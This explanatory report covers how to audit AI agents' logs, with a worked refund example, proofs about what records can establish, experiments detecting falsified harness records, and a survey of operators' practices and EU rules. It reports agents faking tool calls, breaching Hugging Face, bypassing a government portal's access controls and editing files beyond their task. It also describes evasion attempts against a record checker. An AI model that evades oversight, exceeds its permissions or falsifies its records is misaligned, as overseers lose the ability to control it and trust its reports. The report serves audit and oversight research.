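All 16 also use information from outside the log, such as the correct answer or a policy. In the refund case, if the shop gave a diagnostic model only Thursday's log and version 8 of the skill, the payment would look correct because 480 is below 500. The error occurred on Monday, in a different record. The model would need version 7 or a separate policy on refund limits to recognise it.

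According to the survey, even detailed logs may lack the evidence needed for a particular conclusion, and they include reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs and outputs. Some tools try to reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. An investigator should label the result as a guess, because the agent didn't write it.

### Missing records and unread records

Good records can still go unused for weeks. Three incidents in 2026 had very different delays, although their published dates do not all measure the same thing.

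| Incident | Action | Discovery or notification | Interval | Were records missing or unread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days from the first compromise | Staff had read some warnings but missed their significance |
| Services Australia | 18 June | The agency received notice on 10 September | 84 days | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | AISI detected unusual traffic on 28 July | Up to 3 days | Probably unread |

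OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack began. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. The responders took the store offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

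According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. Better logging alone would not have solved the problem, because responders had already found the message board in June. They needed a rule requiring a halt or a report to senior staff whenever agents communicated across isolated tests.

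Investigators needed separate records from Hugging Face and OpenAI to link the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that those agents were responsible. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server.

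In the Services Australia case, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal and opened non-public files. The account in Infosecurity Magazine gives the dates of access and notification but not the date OpenAI discovered the access. The 84 days between access and notification could therefore reflect missing records, records that nobody read, or a delay in telling the agency after OpenAI knew, and each would require a different remedy.

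AISI, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, explains in its *Incident Report* that it had given agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI could list these actions afterwards, which suggests that the records existed but nobody had recognised the problem until unusual data transfers raised an alarm.

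The often-quoted response time of an hour is measured from that alarm. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the start of the activity to 25 July, three days earlier. Accounts differ on what happened within the hour. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article says that AISI contained the incident, while Cyber Daily says that it launched an investigation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI ended the tests and isolated the affected systems, then disabled access to the models later that day. The response was still quick, but detection took much longer than an hour if the first actions occurred on 25 July.

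AISI's investigation also found a possible cause in the agents' instructions, which, according to Pinsent Masons, did not explicitly say what the agents must not do on the internet. An investigator can confirm an omission like this by checking a stored copy of the scaffold.

With a daily list of refunds above 50 euros, someone at the shop would have noticed the 480-euro payment on Thursday evening. One named person should be responsible for reading the list.

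### Replaying a run and running it again

An investigator can reconstruct what the agent did during the refund by replaying its recorded outputs. Calling the model again would create new behaviour instead.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that rebuilds an agent's state from an append-only log. The log contains every response from the model and its tools. ActiveGraph identifies each model request by a hash of its full contents, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. When the same request comes up during replay, ActiveGraph returns the recorded response instead of calling the model. Replay is deterministic, so the same log always produces the same state.

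In strict mode, ActiveGraph also runs the agent's own code again and compares each new event with the recorded one, stopping at the first difference. This can expose code that depends on something outside the log, such as the current time. In permissive mode, a request that no longer matches the log goes to the live model. An investigator who edits a skill and then uses permissive mode will get a mixture of old and new responses, and should not present the result as a record of the original run.

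Nakajima demonstrated replay on an investment-research example with 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced identical logs, which confirms that the mechanism works in this example. Both runs used recorded responses, so they do not show whether a live model would behave consistently. Replay also cannot test whether a recorded response was true, because it would reproduce a faked tool result exactly.

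To investigate whether Monday's edit caused the refund, the shop has to run the model again. ActiveGraph can create a fork, a new run that shares the original log up to a chosen event and then continues separately. The investigator could fork the run just before the agent read the refund skill, substitute version 7 and let the model respond. As in the tests before approval, the payment tool must not move real money.

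The comparison also needs repeated runs. Suppose the investigator ran each version 20 times, and the agent paid 480 euros in 18 runs with version 8 but only 2 with version 7. This would be strong evidence that the edit made the payment more likely. The two payments under version 7 would also show that the old text did not reliably prevent the payment. But the test could not establish what the agent would have done on Thursday with the old skill.

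Investigators also need the model to be available if they want to run it again. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The team could study what the agents had written but could not test how the model would have behaved with different instructions. A shop that rents its model should run its comparison before the provider retires that version.

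## What can an intact log fail to show?

On Thursday, the shop's logging program wrote entries for refunds of 20, 480 and 35 euros, and the toy hash chain ended in 237. Suppose the harness had paid the 480 euros without writing an entry. The entry for 35 euros would then directly follow the one for 20, with a hash of 31 × 20 + 35 = 655. A checking program would recalculate 20 and 655, find no mismatch and accept the log. The accountant's checkpoint would not help, because the shop would have sent 655 on Thursday evening and the log would still end in 655 on Friday.

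This log has integrity because nobody has altered its entries, but it is incomplete because a relevant event is missing. Numbering the entries would expose a later deletion, which leaves a hole in the sequence. It would not expose this gap, because the logging program assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, makes a similar distinction between the integrity of a record and the authenticity of its capture. A compromised logging program could suppress a real event, write a harmless substitute and send the substitute's hash to an outside party. That party's copy would prove only that nobody had changed the substitute. Brömme has not tested this design, but the limit applies regardless, because a hash is computed from whatever record the program supplies.

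Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per model reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the whole reply, asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor its own refusal. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had dropped 21 of them because they came in replies with several calls, and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. It never carried out the refused calls, so they did no harm, but an investigator looking for what the agent had attempted would not find them or any sign that they were missing.

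Missing approvals are just as ambiguous. Nian and colleagues point out that a record with no approval step may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase could distinguish the two cases, though the same doubt would remain if the harness failed to write the markers.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves what an auditor can conclude from records like these about claims that cover many actions, such as "a supervisor approved every refund above 100 euros on Thursday". Before examining any evidence, the auditor and the operator fix the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records to use and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

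The proofs rest on three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as an authorization server run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

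A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. By Lemma 1, a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories leave the same records for the rule to read, but the claim is true in one history and false in the other. The rule must give the same verdict in both histories because the records it reads are the same, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

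In the first history, the shop's agent paid 20 and 35 euros in one day. In the second, it also paid 480 euros without a supervisor's consent and left that payment out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, with two entries and the hashes 20 and 655, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell whether the claim is true.

The first of three corollaries that Zhao derives from the lemma concerns coverage. If, in every possible history, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the rule reads, then a sound rule can never return "supported". Given any history in which the claim is true, adding a forbidden payment that the audited party leaves out of its log makes the claim false but leaves the records the same, so the lemma applies.

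The corollary on authorization applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the amount and recipient. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can support the claim that it was authorized. The proof uses a second history with the same payment and the same log, but in which nobody gave the approval. An approval that appears only in the agent's log is consistent with both histories, so it cannot establish that a person approved the payment.

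By the corollary on integrity, hash chains, signatures and checkpoints cannot justify a verdict of "supported" under the same condition as the first corollary, even if an outsider holds the checkpoints. If the agent makes a payment without logging it, the entries they protect stay the same, so every check still succeeds.

It takes much less evidence to contradict a claim than to establish it. Suppose the claim is that supervisors approved all of a shop's thousand refunds. If the records show a 480-euro refund, and an independent log of supervisors' approvals, complete for the relevant period, contains none that covers it, the records rule out the claim. That one refund is enough, even though a thousand correct entries in the shop's own log could not establish that the claim was true.

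The corollaries on coverage and integrity depend mainly on the possibility that actions are left out of the log. If the agent had no way to pay without creating an entry, the history with the hidden refund would be impossible. Systems that hold an action until its entry is safely stored, such as those described earlier, are meant to prevent unlogged payments. But if the shop runs such a system itself, a customer still has to trust that the agent has no other way to pay.

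The verdict of "contradicted" depends on different assumptions. The approvals log must be complete, because otherwise a missing approval may only be a lost entry. The auditor must also be able to trust an entry in which the agent reports its own action. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so an auditor should look for the action in a second record.

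The lemma treats a possible omission like a probable one. An auditor might reasonably place some trust in the log of a well-run organization with no motive to hide anything. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which professional auditors use in such judgements. The results are more useful for deciding which records to ask for than for estimating the chance that something is missing.

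### One claim about emails in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a period, policy or record. Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 fell within a grant that a signed-in person had approved beforehand.

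A grant is a permission from an authorization server, a separate program that verifies who a user is and records what that user has allowed. In this case, each grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The auditor has the log the agent keeps, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of every outgoing email with the hash of its attachment.

| Evidence | What it shows | Verdict |
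|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only | The agent can email any address, and its set-up includes an approval step | Undecidable for March, because a configuration does not list any emails |
| Email tx-19 | A user approved a grant at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15; the recipient and hash match in all three records | This email met the policy |
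| Email tx-23 | The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log contains no grant for it | The email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31 | The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving data | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log | The agent's signed log passes every check but contains only three emails | Undecidable for this email |

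The match for tx-19 does not support the claim about March, because that claim would require the auditor to match every other delivery as well. The auditor should not report tx-31 as a violation, since the missing grant may have been in the lost log. Zhao would report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

The fourth email has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The firm could settle this in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

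The verdict on tx-23 depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The audited party runs the chat interface, so it could log a confirmation that nobody gave. The confirmation also contains only a user's name and a time, whereas a grant would name the recipient and the exact attachment. Zhao recommends that the gateway compare those details with the email before delivering it. Zhao also quotes a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for agent identity, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

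The user may still have wanted the agent to send tx-23. If so, the firm's original statement was true of this email in the ordinary sense, and only the narrower claim was false. The grant requirement comes from the firm's own policy, so a firm with a looser policy would reach a different verdict from the same records.

Requiring a grant for each email could also wear out the approvers. Zhao would let one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so that a person approves the batch once and an auditor can still check each email against the grant.

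Zhao invented these records for teaching and ran no agent. The paper proposes a proper test, which nobody has yet carried out. Researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### False records with a valid hash chain

As evidence for the corollary on integrity, Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who modified aider, an open-source coding assistant, to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of its record. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. A hash chain over aider's record passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers' ledger, a separate log outside the harness, revealed all 28 false records.

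The hash chain was bound to fail this test because it covered whatever aider wrote, true or false. The test was also easy for the ledger, since the researchers knew which falsehoods they had planted. Their later tests give a better idea of how well the method works.

A harness cannot avoid calling the model or acting on files and programs, so the ledger records both. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program started and every file changed. A checking program then splits the harness's record into small units, such as one tool call's arguments or one tool result, and compares them with the ledger. A unit that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and one that appears only in the harness's record was added or changed.

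| Test | Planted alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged for additions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writes false records while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records from five harnesses, using a DeepSeek model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses using GPT-5.5, with the checking rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The two other harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

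The count of one false alarm in the second test makes the program look more accurate than it is. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, so the rules need exemptions. Dai and colleagues added some of them after reading the records. The program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions they had named in advance. The tests with GPT-5.5 avoid this problem and are the strongest evidence.

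The researchers also gave another model the rules and asked it to write additions that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line correction caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

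Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for a ledger. Dai and colleagues asked three language models whether records had been altered, using alterations screened to be hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

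The models were much better at naming the software fault the agent had worked on, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator can therefore use a model to get a useful account of a run from a long log, but should not rely on the model to judge whether the log is genuine.

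A single operator ran all of these tests, using programming tasks that took no more than seven minutes. The detection rates may differ for an agent that answers customers and pays refunds through outside services. But the underlying problem is probably common. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

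### Comparing the log with an independent record

The shop's payment provider already keeps an independent record of refunds. To reconcile the agent's log with that record, the shop exports Thursday's entries from both, matches them by correlation identifier, and compares the amounts and recipients. If the agent had left out the 480-euro refund and had also logged one of 60 euros that the provider has no record of, both refunds would turn up as unmatched entries.

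| Agent's log | Payment provider | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 20 euros | The records agree |
| No entry | 480 euros | The harness failed to log the payment, the agent used another route, or a person used the agent's account |
| 35 euros | 35 euros | The records agree |
| 60 euros | No entry | The payment failed, the provider has not processed it yet, or the entry is false |

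The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking each of the agent's entries against the provider's record would expose the doubtful 60 euros but miss the 480. Checking each of the provider's payments against the agent's log would do the reverse.

The provider's record shows that the shop paid 480 euros, but not whether a supervisor agreed to the payment. The shop needs another record to check that, from a system the agent does not control, such as an approvals server.

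A second record also duplicates information about customers. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed to check the claim, and limiting who can read the record and how long the shop keeps it. A payment record with the amount, recipient, time and correlation identifier would be enough here, without the customer's messages.

### Actions and actors that a second record misses

The payment provider sees only the payments that pass through it. If the agent could also issue gift vouchers from the shop's own database, it could give away 480 euros without the provider's knowledge. Zhao therefore recommends a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. The operator must also close other routes. In the GPT-5.5 tests, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no harness connected to the outside by another route in any of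 the 84 runs.

A false statement can enter the independent record too. Dai and colleagues built a harness that told the model a failed test had passed and wrote the same thing in its own log. The independent ledger's record of model traffic then contained the false statement. Its record of program runs exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code. But that record would not have revealed a change to a result's content that left the exit code the same.

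Shared accounts create the ambiguity in Zhao's fourth email. If the shop's agent and its staff use the same login for the payment provider, the provider's record cannot show which of them sent the 480 euros. Giving each agent its own credentials is an easy fix, provided that no person or other agent can use them.

A record is independent only of particular parties. Zhao treats a mail gateway as independent if another team at the firm runs it. That may satisfy a manager investigating the agent's developers, but a customer in a dispute with the whole firm has reason to want evidence from outside it. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem because whoever operated their ledger could have rewritten it. They retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned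 copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents from several companies work together. Suppose the shop's agent asks a delivery company's agent to settle a complaint, and that agent uses a third company's skill to order a refund. The payment provider sees the last request, but its record may not show that the shop's agent started the process or why the delivery company's agent chose that skill. Each company may have an accurate log of its own part but be unwilling to share it.

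A correlation identifier passed from company to company would help if every company preserved it. Nian and colleagues list two parts of this problem as unsolved: recording the full chain when frameworks use different log formats, and reaching a joint verdict when no company has the complete record. Zhao's proofs do not cover chains of delegating agents.

### Why the model acted and what the approver understood

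Even a complete record of Thursday's actions would not show why the agent paid the 480 euros. The refund skill permitted it, but the customer's insistence or a note in memory might also have influenced the model. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace shows what each step did but not which earlier information the step relied on, so an investigator has to infer that. Brömme notes that the recorded order of two events does not prove that the first caused the second.

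If the log includes the model's written reasoning, the investigator may find a sentence such as "The policy allows refunds up to 500 euros." A trustworthy log proves that the model produced that sentence before it requested the payment. The sentence may correctly explain the request, but the model could have produced the same sentence in a run where it requested the payment because of the customer's threats. Dai and colleagues similarly treat a ledger entry as proof that the model produced certain words, but not that the words are true.

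Written reasoning is still useful as a lead, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation. In the refund case, the investigator could use the sentence to decide what to change when rerunning the agent, such as removing the customer's threats. Like the comparison of versions 7 and 8, the reruns would show how the agent tends to behave but wouldn't prove what happened on Thursday.

An intact log also cannot show what an approver understood. In Zhao's case, the grant for tx-19 shows that a particular user approved a particular document for a particular recipient, but not that the user had opened the document or knew what was in it. Similarly, the reviewer's acceptance of the 500-euro limit does not show that they noticed it. The investigator has to ask them, and the answer may be mistaken or self-serving.

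The shop can collect better evidence in advance by making reviewers do something that requires attention. For example, the approval page could have the reviewer type the new refund limit before accepting it. The log would then show that the reviewer had at least read the number, but not that they had considered the consequences.

A second record also cannot settle whether the agent broke a rule that calls for judgement. For example, whether an email disclosed information that could identify a customer depends on what the text means and what the recipient already knew. The record helps only by giving the auditor a reliable copy of the email to read.

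### What survives when the logs are missing

If the shop lost Thursday's action log, the payment provider could still supply the amount, time and recipient of the refund. The version history would show that version 8 was the approved version that day. But without the log entry and its manifest hash, the investigator could not confirm that the agent had loaded version 8. The customer might have a copy of the chat, but it would not contain the agent's tool calls.

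Researchers have also tried to recover evidence from an agent's text. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a report that several agents wrote together and someone then copied into an email without the agents' names or the log. Their method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent a secret key and uses it to leave a faint statistical pattern in that agent's writing.

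A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of scored candidates. The tracing method slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding words. An auditor who has all the keys can later measure how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of x_j(a) for the w tokens starting at position t

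Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a, and w is the number of tokens in the window. A single token gives very little evidence of which agent wrote it, but the average over many tokens is usually highest for the agent that wrote them. The auditor moves the window along the text and looks for shifts in the average scores, which suggest that another agent has taken over.

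The researchers tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, and on transcripts of failed tasks with the agents' names removed. In the second test, a language model tried to identify which agent caused each failure and at which step.

| Task | With tracing | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each token to the right agent | 82–87% correct | 19–32% for language models that guessed from the text; 74–84% for two existing watermarking methods with one key per agent |
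| Name the agent responsible for a failure, names removed | 21.5–24.5% correct | 0–4.2% without tracing; 33–54% with tracing and the names left in |
| Find the exact step that caused the failure, names removed | 4.5–14.7% correct | 3.2–10.3% without tracing |

The method identifies who wrote what fairly well, but an investigator needs more than that. Even with the traced names restored, the model named the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of the failures, and it was only slightly better at finding the faulty step. Existing watermarks assign tokens almost as well as the new method, so much of the benefit comes from giving each agent a key at all.

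An operator has to build the tracing in before the agents write anything, and the agents have to cooperate. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the pattern, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues present these results as a last resort and state that the method cannot repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy.

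The method would add little for the shop. The shop has one support agent, so it is clear who wrote the chat messages, and a payment contains no prose in which to hide a pattern. Backing up the action log where the agent cannot reach it would be more useful.

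## Who keeps these records in practice, and what do the rules require?

The shop in the running example keeps a log, manifests and approval records. Operators of real agents keep some of these, and their designs differ most in who writes the log and who must approve changes. Four examples range from a research service to one person's own agent.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where coding agents help scientists write and run computations on shared research computers. Microsoft's *Audit* documents the logging in Entrabot, an agent that sends Teams messages and handles files under its own account. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) presents Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for its customers. *Lessons and Failure Modes* is an operator's account of ASH, a small system they run themselves.

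| System | Who writes the log | What has versions | What needs a person's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PegasusAI Studio | The chat engine, through a central collector; the job scheduler keeps its own record | Skills, agent roles, templates and documentation sources | Submitting any workflow; writing outside the user's project folders |
| Entrabot | The model, through a logging tool, and a wrapper around file operations | The audit documentation names nothing | The audit documentation requires a log entry, not consent |
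| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's platform | Model, system prompt, tools and skills, as one configuration | Tool calls that the customer's settings hold for confirmation |
| ASH | A program that the harness runs around each tool call | Project files, in Git | Changes to files on a protected list |

### A shared research service

Agents in PegasusAI Studio run under the identity of the scientist who started them and have only that person's permissions. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to computers, therefore records each job under the scientist's name. The facility always has a person to ask about a job, but it cannot tell from the scheduler's record whether the scientist or the agent submitted it.

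The service always records usage figures, such as the number of tokens and the length of each tool call. It keeps prompts and tool arguments only for scientists who opt in, and the collector strips this content from any trace without a consent marker. If a scientist declined, an investigator could learn from the usage figures that the agent had called a tool, but not what the call contained. The investigator could not tell from those figures alone whether the agent had followed a rule about the content of calls.

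The facility keeps its skills and agent roles in one repository. Programs of about a hundred lines each translate them into the formats that five coding agents read. The facility previously maintained two copies by hand, which diverged until one contained instructions for using Docker and the other for using Apptainer, a different program for packaging software. The automated build now fails if a second copy appears in the application's code. Each container uses a fixed revision of the repository, and an administrator can move it to a newer or older revision.

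Agents may edit files in the scientist's workflow and data folders without asking. They need consent to write elsewhere in the home directory, because such an edit could change their own permission settings. They also need consent for every workflow submission, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

In one case, an agent tried to reproduce the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87, and its first two runs on the service failed. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the missing software packages and submitted a third run, which completed all 55 jobs. The failures, the edits and the successful run all remain in the workflow and scheduler records. Thareja and colleagues still require confirmation before an agent takes any state-changing action outside the project folders. They plan to use records of failed runs and user ratings to learn which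 actions rarely need correction, but had no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote the paper.

### A log that the model helps to write

Entrabot's instructions tell the model to call a logging tool before it acts on a user's behalf. A wrapper around each file operation also writes an entry marked "pending" beforehand and another marked "success" or "failure" afterwards. The wrapper's entries deserve more weight because the model does not write them. Each entry records whether the agent acted under its own identity or with a person's credentials. PegasusAI Studio's scheduler cannot show this.

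Microsoft claims that the log "proves the agent (not the human) performed each action", but the documented design supports a weaker claim. The entries are lines in a daily text file in the account's home directory, with no hash chain. If the program cannot retrieve the agent's identity, it writes "unknown".

The instructions also require that an action not proceed if logging fails, but the logging module does not enforce this, so each part of the software that needs the rule has to catch the error and stop. The logging requirement is in a prompt file, so an edit to that file could remove it for any action without a wrapper. An operator should therefore require approval for changes to the file.

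### Hosted agents with numbered versions

According to Anthropic, a Managed Agents session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, stored outside the process that runs the agent. When the agent needs permission to use a tool, Anthropic's interface records the answer as an event with that call's identifier, so an investigator can find the action and its approval in the same log. These claims come from Anthropic's description of its own product, not from an outside test.

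The customer can delete a whole session, so a shop that wanted to hide a bad refund could remove the evidence from the platform without altering any entry. A checkpoint or a list of session identifiers held by the shop's accountant would expose the deletion.

Anthropic's *Define your agent* explains that the model, system prompt, tools and skills form one configuration with a version number. The number starts at 1 and rises with each change, and the customer can list all past versions. An update must name the version it starts from, so that one employee does not unknowingly overwrite another's edit.

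The documented update creates a new version in a single step, and its response contains dates but no field for an author or approver. The shop would have to keep its own approval records and give the update credential only to a program that checks them. The shop could put each approval record's number in the configuration's metadata, a field for the customer's own notes.

The version number also does not cover the harness, which Anthropic changes as its models develop. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic had the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not need the resets. An investigator therefore cannot assume that two runs with the same version number used the same harness.

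Other suppliers offer similar snapshots. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* recommends saving an agent's configuration as a named version before using it in production. Nobody can edit a named version, but users can delete it. Google Cloud lets operators tie a live deployment to one fixed snapshot, and Microsoft's Foundry lets them mark a version as a draft so that it does not become the default latest version. Someone still has to record who approved a version, because a snapshot preserves only what the version contained.

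### A small system shaped by its accidents

The operator of ASH once asked a helper agent to research a question, and the helper changed code in a file that controlled live operations. The operator noticed and restored the file, then listed the files that no agent may change without a person's approval. One program now logs every tool call, and another checks shell commands for attempts to edit files.

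ASH also compares Git's list of changed files before and after each helper's run. If a file the task did not name has changed, the operator receives an alert. This check takes few resources and does not rely on the helper's account of its work. But it finds edits only after the helper has made them, and Git does not report changes outside the folder it tracks.

The operator tested the protections by asking agents to break them. When Claude Code tried to edit a protected file, the harness blocked the edit, logged the attempt and sent an alert. Some helpers have less protection. The safety-scanning servers prevented them from starting, so the operator turned those servers off for unattended runs and now relies on written instructions and the Git comparison.

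### A proposal to join the records

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed statement for each completed piece of work, such as a code change or a resolved support case. The statement links the result to the logs of the agent sessions that produced it and must name an accountable owner. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing software packages.

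Hashes of the policies and guidelines the agent used are optional, and so are reviewers' names. A shop could therefore issue a valid statement about the 480-euro refund that left out the refund skill and the person who approved it. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature does not show that a statement is true or complete. They describe the system's components but do not report using it in practice.

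### How common are these practices?

The evidence on adoption is indirect. Suppliers' manuals show that customers can save numbered versions, but not how many do so or how many require a second person's approval.

Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan reported 617 security problems and rated 269 critical. About 64% involved tools that accept the model's input without checking it. The scanner placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier.

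These figures measure security, not logging. Nian and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the number of such faults in a project doesn't establish whether it keeps a good log. Dai and colleagues' study of sixteen agent frameworks, described earlier, provides more direct evidence. It found that none of them kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting its writer.

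Nian and colleagues also compared existing approaches to evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI systems. Only two had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Many of these approaches are research proposals, so the comparison is a better guide to what researchers have built than to what businesses use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The table follows the Act as adopted in 2024.

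| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much |
| Article 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation, which describes relevant changes to the system, for ten years |
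| Article 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so some operators will have to keep their logs longer.

The Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its use, not its ability to call tools. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, access to education, credit decisions about individuals and some public benefits. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. The shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both lists, while an agent that decides whether individuals receive loans, like the one in Arslan's test, would normally fall under Annex III.

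Under a 2026 amendment, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, as Zhao reports. Until then, any company that keeps these logs does so voluntarily or because another law or a contract requires it.

Article 12 does not mention hash chains, outside checkpoints or independent records. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A bank could log events automatically and still be unable to show that a person approved every loan.

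The Act deals with changes to the scaffold only indirectly. Under Article 12, the log must help to identify "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and which affect the system's compliance or purpose. A new skill that let an AI loan adviser start rejecting applicants is more likely to count than a reworded greeting. The documentation duty creates a history of relevant changes but does not require a named person to approve each new version of a skill.

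### What the draft standards cover

Standards could turn these broad duties into specific fields and checks. The international project ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European project prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao described guidance on logging as still in preparation in September 2026. The documents Zhao could read specify what a system should record, but not which records would settle a given claim.

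AI 300-1, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would not cover the shop's refund skill. It deals with "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaves complete systems to future work. The shop could follow the draft in documenting its model and never mention that the refund limit had risen to 500 euros. In September 2026, Zhao asked NIST to have developers document the versions of tool definitions along with the model.

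The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity, AIMS, covers more of the problem. It requires tamper-evident audit records and says that authorization policies should be "versioned, reviewable". The versioning recommendation would apply to a refund limit in a policy file, but it is unclear whether it would apply to one in a skill. AIMS lets each operator decide what the policy contains.

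The draft's seven minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as the amount or recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent requested a refund, without recording that it was for 480 euros. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, asks operators to log these details in its 2026 list of agent security risks. AIMS is unfinished, and its requirements are not legally binding.

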